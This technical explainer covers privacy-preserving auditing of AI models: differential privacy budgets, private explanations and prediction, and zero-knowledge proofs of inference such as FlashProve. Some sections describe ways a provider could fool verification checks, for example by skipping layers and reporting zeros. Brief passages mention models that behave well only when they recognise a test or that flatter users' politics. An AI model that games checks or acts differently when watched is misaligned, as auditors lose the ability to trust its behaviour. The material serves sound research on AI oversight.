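A provider can add random noise to each answer so that nobody learns the exact value. But if it draws new noise every time, a recipient can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. When the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from one answer to the next, the average of $T$ answers has a typical error of

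$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Suppose an activation is 0.40 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One answer reveals almost nothing about the value, but the average of 10,000 answers is usually within about 0.01 of it.

If the provider stores each noisy answer and returns it whenever the same question comes back, the recipient can ask slightly different questions instead. Adding a space to a prompt may barely change the explanation, but the new explanation comes with new noise. The answers to some questions are also related by arithmetic. If a recipient has noisy values for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, subtracting the second from the third gives another estimate of $a$. Combining the two estimates reduces the error by 18% without repeating a question. A provider can't anticipate every such combination, so it needs a limit that holds whatever the recipient asks.

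### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit of this kind. Take two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small extra probability $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. The factor is 1.11 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10.

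This guarantee limits membership inference, whatever the attacker already knows. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, the guarantee allows an attack that finds nearly all of them.

The provider has to match the noise to the sensitivity $\Delta$, the largest change that one record can make to the answer. For noise drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) and $\varepsilon$ up to about 1, a standard rule is

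$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a provider clips activation vectors, shortening any longer than $C$ to length $C$, and releases the mean of $n$ of them. Replacing one vector can move the mean by at most $2C/n$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the added noise has a length of about $620\,C/n$. For a mean over 100,000 conversations, that is 0.6% of the maximum length of one vector. For a single conversation, it is 620 times the maximum length, so the result is useless. Noise failed for the same reason in the tests against inversion, which tried to protect individual texts. Differential privacy suits statistics over many records much better than individual traces.

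### Adding up many answers

Differential privacy also gives a way to add up the leakage from many answers, called composition. In basic composition, the values of $\varepsilon$ simply add up, as do those of $\delta$. For $k$ answers at the same $\varepsilon$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = k\,\varepsilon$$

so 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a total of 10. This is pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer reveals as much as it possibly could. In practice, the noise makes some answers point towards the truth about a record and others away from it, so their effects partly cancel. Advanced composition takes this into account, in return for a small extra failure probability $\delta'$:

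$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 0.00001$, the two terms are 4.8 and 1.05, for a total of about 5.9.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 |

Both formulas are valid, so the provider can use whichever gives the smaller total. It can then set a privacy budget, which caps the total $\varepsilon$ across all recipients, since they may pool their answers. Unlike a query budget, a privacy budget is used up more slowly when answers are noisier.

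When $\varepsilon$ is small, the square-root term dominates the advanced formula. To keep the total privacy loss constant over $T$ answers, the provider must therefore multiply the noise in each by about $\sqrt{T}$, which offsets the noise a recipient can remove by averaging. To release 100 different means over the same 100,000 conversations, the provider would need ten times as much noise in each, or about 6% of the maximum vector length instead of 0.6%.

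### Secret samples of records

A provider can reduce the cost of each answer by computing it from a new random sample of the records. If each record has a probability $q$ of being in the sample, the cost falls from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a 1% sample, this is about 0.017. It is much smaller because any given record has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and then the answer can't depend on it. By basic composition, 100 such answers have a total $\varepsilon$ of 1.7 instead of 100. *Private-RAG* (2025) uses this kind of sampling as one of its baselines for answering many questions from a private collection of documents.

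The formula applies only if the provider samples data records and keeps the sample secret. If a recipient finds out that a record was in the sample, the bound on privacy loss for that record goes back up to 1.

Disclosing random positions of an execution trace therefore doesn't qualify. A training record influences the weights behind every position, so opening only some positions doesn't leave the record out. The auditor also knows which positions the provider opened. The opened values are exact, so there is no $\varepsilon$ for sampling to reduce.

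A mean over a secret 1% of users' conversations could qualify if noise were added to it. But the auditor would have to trust the provider to draw the sample fairly, because revealing which conversations were in it would undo the benefit.

### Which records the guarantee covers

A value of $\varepsilon$ means little until the provider specifies what counts as a record. A guarantee for training examples doesn't hide the model's weights, and one for users' prompts doesn't cover the training data. If each conversation is a record, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ becomes $\varepsilon = 5$ for a user with 50 conversations. None of these guarantees hides facts about the data as a whole, such as what share of a clinic's patients have heart disease.

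Differentially private training protects a model's training records, but not its weights or its users' prompts. The developer limits how much each example can change the weights at each training step, and adds noise to the change. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* that the model's owner can then reveal any number of predictions, or even the weights themselves, without weakening the guarantee. Nothing computed from a differentially private result can reveal more about the original records. Explanation and proof queries therefore use no more of the privacy budget for those records, however many follow. But solving for the weights remains just as easy, and the noise doesn't protect users' prompts because they arrive after training.

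### Private explanations

If the developer has already trained the model without this protection, the provider has to add noise to the answers. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2022) describes a way to do this for explanations similar to LIME's. The method fits a simple model, of the kind LIME uses, to the predictions for a collection of stored records, giving more weight to those near the query. It adds noise at each of the many small steps of the fitting. In tests on film reviews with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words matched LIME's.

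Every new explanation uses some of the budget, so Patel and colleagues' system reuses old ones. If a query is very close to one that the system has already explained from scratch, the system returns the earlier explanation without using any budget. Otherwise, it starts from the most suitable earlier explanation, which usually takes fewer steps. In a test with 4,500 queries about 1.5 million census records, only 73 queries needed the full 300 steps, and the average was 121. The system used most of its budget on roughly the first 100 queries.

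This protects the stored records, but not necessarily the training data. The guarantee for the training data weakens in proportion to the number of stored records. With 1.5 million stored records and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 per explanation, $\varepsilon$ for the training data is about 15,000, which gives no protection. Patel and colleagues show that no general method could do much better, because one training record could, in an extreme case, change every prediction the model makes. A provider that takes its stored records from the training data therefore still needs to train the model privately.

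Private training can make a model much less accurate. In one study, a classifier for film reviews was right 83.6% of the time with ordinary training. With private training, its accuracy was 81% at $\varepsilon = 10$, 74% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 52% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, barely better than guessing.

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried lighter measures on image explanations, including adding noise, clipping and hiding some of the scores. These reduced measured membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and reduced the explanations' usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. But those figures come from particular attacks, and don't establish a limit on what someone could learn by averaging many noisy explanations.

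### Private prediction

Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, study how to protect the training data when users see only a model's predictions. They define a private interface as one whose entire exchange with a user is differentially private, even if the user chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. In their simplest method, the provider splits the training data into separate parts and trains an ordinary model on each. The models vote on every query, and the provider adds randomness to the result. Each training record can influence only one model, so it can change only one vote.

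Voting requires no special training method, but every answer uses up some of the budget. Van der Maaten and Hannun compared voting with private training on images of handwritten digits, using a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. When $\delta$ was zero, voting was more accurate for up to about 80 predictions, after which private training did better. When they allowed a $\delta$ of 0.00001, two private training methods did at least as well as voting for any number of predictions. The test used simple linear models, so the exact crossover may not apply elsewhere, but using up budget with each answer is a serious disadvantage for a service that answers thousands of queries.

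Language models use up a privacy budget even faster because each token is a separate prediction. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) tested an earlier system, PMixED, which blends the predictions of models trained on private data with those of a public model. To stay within a fixed budget over more tokens, PMixED has to rely more on the public model. It kept at most 56% of the improvement the private data could provide, and only 1% to 3% when generating a million tokens.

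Their own method kept 98% over the same range, but with a different kind of guarantee. They made 128 overlapping collections from the private text, each containing about half of it, and trained a small addition to GPT-2 Small on each. One collection, chosen secretly at random, is the real one. For each token, the system compares the 128 models' choices and adds noise based on how much they disagree. If they all agree, it adds no noise, because the choice reveals nothing about which collection is real.

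After a million tokens, an attacker trying to tell whether the real collection contained a given record would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This bound depends on the secret choice among the 128 collections, whereas differential privacy makes no assumption about what an attacker knows beforehand. The method also doesn't keep the text secret. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced models to memorise a marker text, the system produced it about equally often whether or not the chosen model had memorised it, so an attacker could read the text but not tell whether it was in the real collection.

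### Releasing one noisy average

A provider can keep privacy loss from growing with every query by releasing a noisy statistic once and reusing it. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) did this in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* with activations from models that answer questions about images. They divided private examples into separate groups, ran the model on each group and recorded its activations. They then clipped the activations, averaged them over all the groups and added noise. When the model answers later questions, it uses this average in place of some of its activations, which steers it towards the task in the examples. Because the average is already private, the model can reuse it for any number of questions without further privacy loss.

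On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs, the model got about 50% right at $\varepsilon = 1$. It got 55% right with the exact average and 35% without any private examples, so the noise removed only about a quarter of the benefit of those examples. But the true $\varepsilon$ may be closer to 2, because Ngong and colleagues calculate the sensitivity as if changing an example could move a group's clipped activations by at most their maximum length. Activations that reversed direction would move twice as far.

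An auditor could use such an average to study how a model represents a task, though not to check individual replies.

### An audit of noisy averages

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much a noisy average reveals in practice. They examined systems that put private examples in a language model's prompt. One such system, Embedding Space Aggregation, divides the examples into groups and has the model answer the user's question once for each group. It converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the answer's meaning, then clips the embeddings, averages them and adds Gaussian noise.

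The audit used 20 examples in ten groups of two and worked as follows:

1. Flip a coin to decide whether to replace one example with a canary, a random string that is easy to recognise.
2. Ask a question designed to make the model repeat the canary if it is there.
3. Measure how far the noisy average lies in the direction that canary answers usually take.
4. Guess whether the canary was present, and repeat the test, usually 100 times.

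The table compares the audit's accuracy with $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the highest accuracy that the guarantee allows if $\delta$ is negligible. Random guessing would score 50%.

| ε | Audit accuracy | Highest accuracy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 88.3% | 99.97% |
| No noise | 95.8% | 100% |

More noise made the canary harder to detect, and the accuracy stayed within the limits. A better attack might come closer to those limits, so this doesn't show that the system is safer than its guarantee. Choi and colleagues also converted their results into estimates of $\varepsilon$ for three models and two text-writing tasks. The estimates were about 2.1 when the system's $\varepsilon$ was set to 8. They were still only 2.2 to 2.8 with no noise, when there is no guarantee and the true $\varepsilon$ is unlimited. The audit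 evidently can't measure large leaks, so a low estimate at $\varepsilon = 8$ is not reassuring.

The auditor saw the noisy average itself, as a recipient of aggregated activations would. An ordinary user of this system sees only a text chosen to match the average, and that text probably reveals less.

Choi and colleagues tested single questions and left repeated ones to future work. If the audit's scores follow bell curves and each answer has independent noise, averaging 25 answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ would raise the accuracy from 59% to about 88%, the same as for a single answer at $\varepsilon = 8$. A provider that advertises $\varepsilon = 1$ per answer therefore also needs to state how many answers it will give.

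### When the budget runs out

If the provider keeps answering after the budget runs out, the guarantee gets weaker. Resetting the count every month doesn't restore it, because recipients keep their old answers. By basic composition, a provider that uses an $\varepsilon$ of 1 each month on the same records has used a total of 12 after a year.

The provider can instead produce new explanations from those it has already released, without consulting the private records again, as Patel and colleagues' system does. In their tests, these explanations were less accurate but caused no further privacy loss. They may be good enough for a researcher studying a fixed model. But an auditor checking whether the provider has switched models needs fresh evidence, because explanations built from old answers would look the same after a switch.

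New records have their own privacy budget. A mean over next month's conversations reveals nothing about this month's, so an auditor can keep receiving monthly averages without weakening the guarantee for any one conversation. But privacy loss still adds up for a person who writes every month. Training records aren't replaced each month, and training another model on the same records adds to their total privacy loss.

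*Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) describes a theoretical way to make unlimited predictions. With earlier methods, the number of predictions could grow at most with the square of the amount of training data. The newer methods also learn from users' queries, so they have to protect those queries as well as the training data.

Better planning can make a privacy budget last longer. *LAPRAS* (Mundra, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) predicts which database queries are likely to arrive, prepares private answers to them together, and reserves part of the budget for unexpected ones. This approach might suit routine audits, because many of their questions are predictable.

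*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds up the actual privacy loss from each query, instead of the maximum possible loss, and stops answering when the total exceeds the privacy budget. In favourable cases this allows many more answers. But the actual loss can depend on private information, so the guarantee has to cover when the system stops as well as the answers it gives.

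## Can a proof avoid disclosing activations at all?

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed a reply correctly without disclosing any activations or weights, even approximately. Adding noise, by contrast, makes each answer less accurate, and the privacy budget still runs out.

The verifier still has to receive some data, so the definition asks whether the verifier could have produced that data alone. Let $C$ be the public commitment to the weights $W$, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the reply. The transcript is everything that passes between the two sides during the proof. The proof is zero-knowledge if some procedure, the simulator, can produce transcripts without access to $W$ that nobody can tell from real ones:

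$$\text{Simulator}(C, x, y) \approx \text{Transcript}(C, x, y, W)$$

The transcripts don't help an attacker. Any method that could work out a weight from real transcripts would also work on simulated ones, which anyone can make from public information.

This also limits what many proofs can reveal together. Suppose the best test for telling a real transcript from a simulated one beats guessing by at most $\delta$. With $T$ proofs that use independent randomness, the best test beats guessing by at most $T\delta$. If $\delta$ is $2^{-100}$, that bound is about $2^{-60}$ for a trillion proofs, which is still negligible.

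### Checking a neuron without seeing its values

Take a neuron with activations 2 and 3 as inputs and weights 5 and −2, so its weighted sum is 4. All arithmetic here is modulo 101, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The provider has committed to all five numbers, using commitments that anyone can add together. Adding the commitments to two numbers gives a commitment to their sum, without opening either. The check then has four steps:

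1. The provider draws a random mask $r_i$ for each activation $x_i$ and $s_i$ for each weight $w_i$. It commits to the masks, and also to $t_0 = \sum_i r_i s_i$ and $t_1 = \sum_i (r_i w_i + s_i x_i)$.
2. The verifier sends a random number $c$.
3. The provider sends the masked values $\alpha_i = r_i + c\,x_i$ and $\beta_i = s_i + c\,w_i$.
4. The verifier checks that these match the commitments and that, for the committed sum $y$,

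$$\sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i = t_0 + c\,t_1 + c^2 y$$

The verifier adds the commitments to $t_0$, $t_1$ and $y$ in the right proportions, and the provider opens only the total. If the masks are 40 and 7 for the activations and 13 and 88 for the weights, and $c$ is 3, the verifier receives 46, 16, 28 and 82. Every mask from 0 to 100 was equally likely, so the verifier learns nothing about the neuron from these four numbers.

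If the provider had committed to a false sum, the two sides of the equation would agree for at most two of the 101 possible values of $c$. Real systems use much larger primes. FlashProve's is close to $2^{64}$, so a false sum would have about a one in nine billion billion chance of passing this check.

A simulator can choose $c$ and the four masked values at random, then compute commitments that fit them. Its transcript looks exactly like a real one. A dishonest provider can't do the same, because it has to send the commitments before it learns $c$.

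Each proof needs new masks. If the provider reused the mask 40 and the verifier sent $c = 5$, the first masked activation would be 50. The verifier could subtract the earlier value of 46 to get 4, then divide by the difference between the two challenges to get 2, the secret activation. Song therefore requires the provider to erase each proof's masks after releasing the proof, and never to restore them from a saved copy of the machine's state.

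### From one neuron to a whole model

A verifier can check a layer by choosing random multipliers and checking one weighted sum of all the layer's outputs. If any output is wrong, the sum is almost certainly wrong too. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving that a developer trained a model as claimed, the prover combines the rows of a weight matrix in this way. It then proves that the combined row gives the right result without sending the row itself.

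The commitment also needs randomness, or an auditor could guess a row of low-precision weights and check the guess against the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* adds a random number to each row's commitment, which makes every possible row equally consistent with it, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't work out the row from the commitment.

Nonlinear functions need another method. FlashProve replaces them with tables of whole-number inputs and outputs, so the provider has to prove that every hidden pair appears in a table without showing which pair it is. A common method, LogUp, combines each pair into a single number $a_i$ and checks that

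$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z-a_i} = \sum_{v \in \text{table}} \frac{m(v)}{Z-v}$$

at a random $Z$, where $m(v)$ is the number of times the entry $v$ occurs. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can cancel.

*NanoZK* (2026) shows how to link the proofs for separate layers. Each proof shows that a layer's committed output follows from its committed input, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. The verifier can therefore check the computation from prompt to reply without seeing the activations in between.

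### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it as a research prototype on 2 November 2026. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. FlashProve works only with models of this type.

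The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. It can then prove about 110 tokens per second with one H100 graphics card and 24 processor cores. According to Help Net Security, a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and the client also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once. Checking a proof without a graphics card takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

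Earlier systems were far slower than FlashProve, which would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving a reply still takes much more GPU time than running the model. Anthropic measured 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, widely used software for serving models, needs to process the same text as a prompt. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio for a written reply would probably be lower. Even so, few providers would want to prove every reply. Proving only the replies that an auditor picks at random would take much less GPU time, but the audit would work only if the provider couldn't predict which replies would be picked.

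By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token in the reply, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability after a given stretch of text. Anthropic also tested checking every token and found no measurable difference in speed. But FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, which most services use to vary their replies. Solberg also notes that if a provider cut a reply short, the shortened version would pass as complete.

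### The proved model and the served model

FlashProve's proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, which usually predicts the same next token as the ordinary floating-point version. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the most likely token differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. But if each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match in full less than 0.1% of the time.

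Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest provider serving the ordinary model would therefore fail a strict check of the whole reply nearly every time.

One solution is to serve the whole-number model itself, so that the proof covers what customers receive. FlashProve also supports another solution, a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the model's first choice within set limits. But this rule doesn't establish how the provider generated the text, because a cheaper model that writes similar text might stay within the limits. An auditor would need to test the rule against likely substitutes before relying on it.

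### Bugs in the prover and the verifier

Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is zero-knowledge and that it rejects false statements. They also wrote a verifier in Lean. A faster verifier in C++ has no formal guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

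A bug in the prover can't make the Lean verifier accept a false statement. But it could leak the weights, for example by reusing a mask, and the verifier might not detect the leak because the proof would still be valid. Keeping the provider's secrets therefore depends on the prover program, which no one has formally verified.

### Why the commitment runs out

FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, after which the provider has to commit to the weights again. That is about 16.5 million requests in full batches of 24, but only 688,127 if the provider proves one request at a time.

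FlashProve uses a Reed–Solomon code, like Sable, where opened code values eventually reveal the weights. A provider can delay this by adding random numbers before it encodes them. Suppose the weights are 3 and 2 and the random numbers are 40 and 75. Again modulo 101, the code consists of values of

$$f(x) = 3 + 2x + 40x^2 + 75x^3$$

The provider never opens $f(0)$, because that is the first weight. If it opens $f(1) = 19$ and $f(2) = 60$, the verifier learns nothing about the weights, since any two weights fit these values with a suitable choice of random numbers. For example, weights of 50 and 9 fit with random numbers of 23 and 38. But a third opening, $f(3) = 71$, rules out those two weights, and a fourth reveals both weights and both random numbers.

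Two random numbers therefore protect two openings. If a provider adds $P$ random numbers and each batch opens $q$ new values, the commitment can safely serve $P/q$ batches. This is probably why FlashProve has a limit, as Song's general result suggests. That limit is safer than the figure of 19,000 proofs for Sable, because this kind of hiding commitment reveals nothing about the weights until the random numbers are used up.

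At FlashProve's measured speed, one H100 would take almost five years to use up a commitment, but a provider with 1,000 H100s would take less than two days. Renewing the commitment takes only 39 minutes of computing, but the new commitment looks unrelated to the old one. The auditor therefore needs evidence that both contain the same weights, either from someone it trusts or from a further proof.

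### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to avoid both this limit and the whole-number model. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and records the activations as the model runs. After replying, the provider commits to this trace and proves that a random selection of the computation is correct to within the hardware's expected rounding error.

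The provider opens the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier learns which positions the provider opened but not their values. The provider can therefore reuse one commitment for any number of proofs.

The standard version takes 315 samples, with 105 each from the computation on the input, the computation that produces the reply, and the choices of tokens. Song separates the input from the reply because a long prompt could otherwise hide a lot of cheating. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply is only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could write the whole reply with a cheaper model and stay far below the 50% limit.

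The figure of 105 follows from that limit. If at least half of one of these groups is false, 105 samples all miss the false part with probability at most $2^{-105}$. A provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would succeed with probability at most $2^{-41}$, which leaves half of the $2^{-40}$ target for other kinds of error.

The design still allows some cheating. A provider could use a model that needs less computation for 49% of the tokens in every reply. It could also skip attention to earlier tokens that barely affect the result. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a provider that already knew which tokens mattered could save 34% to 55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens without exceeding the allowed error. Recording one more number per attention calculation reduced the savings to 19% to 37%. In practice, a provider would have to guess which tokens to skip, and Song didn't measure how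 much that would save.

Song also found a way to fool an earlier version of the check. A provider could skip every other layer and report zeros as the inputs to the skipped calculations. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so nearly every calculation looked correct. This saved 38% of the computing, but only 0.01% of it counted as false. Song now counts a calculation as false if anything it depends on, up to three steps back, is false. The paper's results show this raising the share counted as false to 98.7%, but its text elsewhere gives 38%, which would still pass at the default limit.

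More ordinary cheating was easy to detect. When the provider substituted a different small model or stored the weights at 4-bit precision, the whole computation counted as false under the new rule. These tests used six prompts on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

The table compares the FlashProve test with Song's largest complete test that hid the weights.

| | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
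| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion weights | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights |
| Computation checked | All of a whole-number version | 315 random samples of the floating-point version |
| Graphics card | H100 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER |
| Proving time | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 65 minutes for 152 tokens |
| Proof size | 19 megabytes | 150 megabytes |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 12 seconds |
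| One-time preparation | 39 minutes | About an hour |
| Limit on use | 688,127 batches | None by design |

The graphics cards differ greatly, but this proof clearly still took a lot of computation, even with sampling. The amount depends mostly on the number of samples, so it should grow slowly as texts get longer. Song estimates that a 32,000-token text would need a proof with 5.2 to 6.6 billion internal values, compared with 5.25 billion in the 152-token test. Nobody has yet run a proof on a text that long.

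A newer version proved Qwen3-0.6B with 153 samples in 7.5 minutes on a more powerful card, and its proof was only 8 megabytes. But Song hasn't yet built a simulator for this version, so it has no established zero-knowledge guarantee. Tests on larger models were also incomplete. The one on Qwen3-4B used only six samples, and the one on Qwen3-30B made public the weights it checked.

### Proving only the sampled part

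The random-path protocol could make the same compromise by keeping its fast commitment to the whole trace but replacing each open disclosure with a zero-knowledge proof about the sampled path. For Llama-2-7B, each proof would cover fewer than a million multiplications, compared with about 450 billion for the full computation on 64 tokens.

The chance of catching a cheat would stay the same, but the auditor would no longer collect weights and activation vectors. The 299 checks in the earlier example, which exposed about 7% of a layer's rows, would expose none. A single altered neuron would still be very hard to find, but the provider could allow more checks, since they would take more computing time without exposing any rows.

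The proof has to hide the activations as well as the weights, since an auditor could use the activations to solve for the weights.

Most of the computation would go into showing that the hidden values match the commitment, because the prover has to do the hashing inside the proof. An early design of Song's proofs rehashed every sampled weight. For Qwen3-0.6B, even six samples needed a proof with at least 10.9 billion internal values. Song's current way of opening weights, together with a simpler method for choosing tokens, reduced this to about 0.7 billion, though that count leaves out some of the work. The random-path protocol would probably also need a different hash function, because common ones such as SHA-256 take a lot of computation to prove.

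Sampling alone doesn't make a proof private. Lim and Yong's system also samples which parts of the computation to prove, but Song notes that their prototype isn't zero-knowledge.

### What can still leak

A zero-knowledge proof hides only what its designers chose to treat as secret. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, such as the number and width of the layers. Song tries to hide most of the architecture too, by making proofs the same size for every model within a public size class, which requires extra computation for smaller models. The current version still reveals roughly how large a model is, and Song leaves hiding one architecture among others for future work.

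Shortcuts that save computation can also leak information. If a prover skips weights that are zero, the proof's size or proving time may reveal how many there are. A mixture of experts raises a similar problem, because the choice of experts depends on both the text and the hidden weights. If some choices took longer to prove than others, a client could learn about them by timing the proofs, and repeated measurements would average out random delays. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's proving time might reveal information about the weights, and the current version does not address this. Releasing proofs at fixed times would address this timing leak.

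The proof also doesn't hide the reply. A competitor can still train a model on the text, and anyone who receives output scores can use them to work out the final matrix. Song's first version doesn't support requests for log-probabilities.

A verifier needs the question, the answer and the commitment to check a FlashProve proof. An outside auditor who checks real traffic therefore reads users' conversations, even though the activations stay hidden. Song's system can hide a provider's own prompts by including them in the commitment, but the user's request and the visible reply remain part of the public statement.

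Explanation queries are harder to protect. A provider can prove that a feature score is 0.4 without showing the activations behind it, but the recipient still learns the score. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal an exact activation. If an auditor can request proofs that an activation is above or below any threshold, each answer can halve the number of possible values, so 16 answers are enough to identify an activation stored in 16 bits. This is true even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, because the proven statements themselves leak the information. The provider therefore still has to limit which statements it will prove, and how many.

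### What a valid proof leaves unchecked

A proof shows that a reply came from the weights in a particular commitment, but the commitment doesn't identify which model those weights belong to. A dishonest provider could commit to a cheaper model and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Ticong notes that customers need to get the commitment's identifier from a trusted party. An evaluator could provide the identifier by recording it when testing the model and checking a proof for each test reply. Later proofs with the same identifier would then refer to the weights the evaluator tested.

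*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a more general problem. A proof about hidden weights shows that some committed weights produce the output, but not that those weights are meaningful.

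## How should an auditing interface combine these measures?

An auditor checking whether a provider has switched models needs far less information than a researcher studying why a model deceives its users. A provider can therefore base each outsider's access on the question they have to answer, and give deeper access only to the few who need it.

### The case for internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which also lets them use the model's weights, activations and gradients and train it further. A black-box auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can't rule out failures on untested inputs. Gradients make the search for inputs that cause failures more efficient. Changing activations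 directly can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text, and a little further training can bring back harmful abilities the developer had suppressed.

One of their examples is a model that may tell users what they want to hear about politics. Test conversations can only find cases where it does this. If a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers, though a better classifier might still be able to tell.

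Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, gives a newer reason for white-box access. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Apollo wants the access partly to counter this by changing the model's activations during the test.

Not every audit needs this much access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it carries fewer risks and shows how the system would behave in practice.

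### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that auditors could work out a model's design or carry knowledge from one company to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, discuss both risks and the staff time that secure access takes. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, cite the leak of Meta's LLaMA. The full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta sent the model to approved researchers in 2023.

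Auditors can also expose data accidentally. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its legitimate tests also use a lot of computing. In May, it found that a bug in a public website could have exposed unpublished data, including some from private models that should never have been in the database. METR believes nobody took the private data.

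Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. This weakens the case for refusing auditors access altogether, but it doesn't weaken the case for keeping raw activations off their computers.

### What evaluators get, and what the rules require

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the text of the model's reasoning. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

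METR got more access in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's summary doesn't mention access to activations. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and could remove confidential details from the published report.

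A METR staff member also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The researcher worked from inside the company, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), so on-site access already has a precedent.

According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, testing was still voluntary in Britain in the summer of 2026, although the AI Security Institute was receiving recent leading models before release.

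Companies can sign a European Union code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators assess these models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients, logits and the model versions with the fewest safety measures as examples of adequate access.

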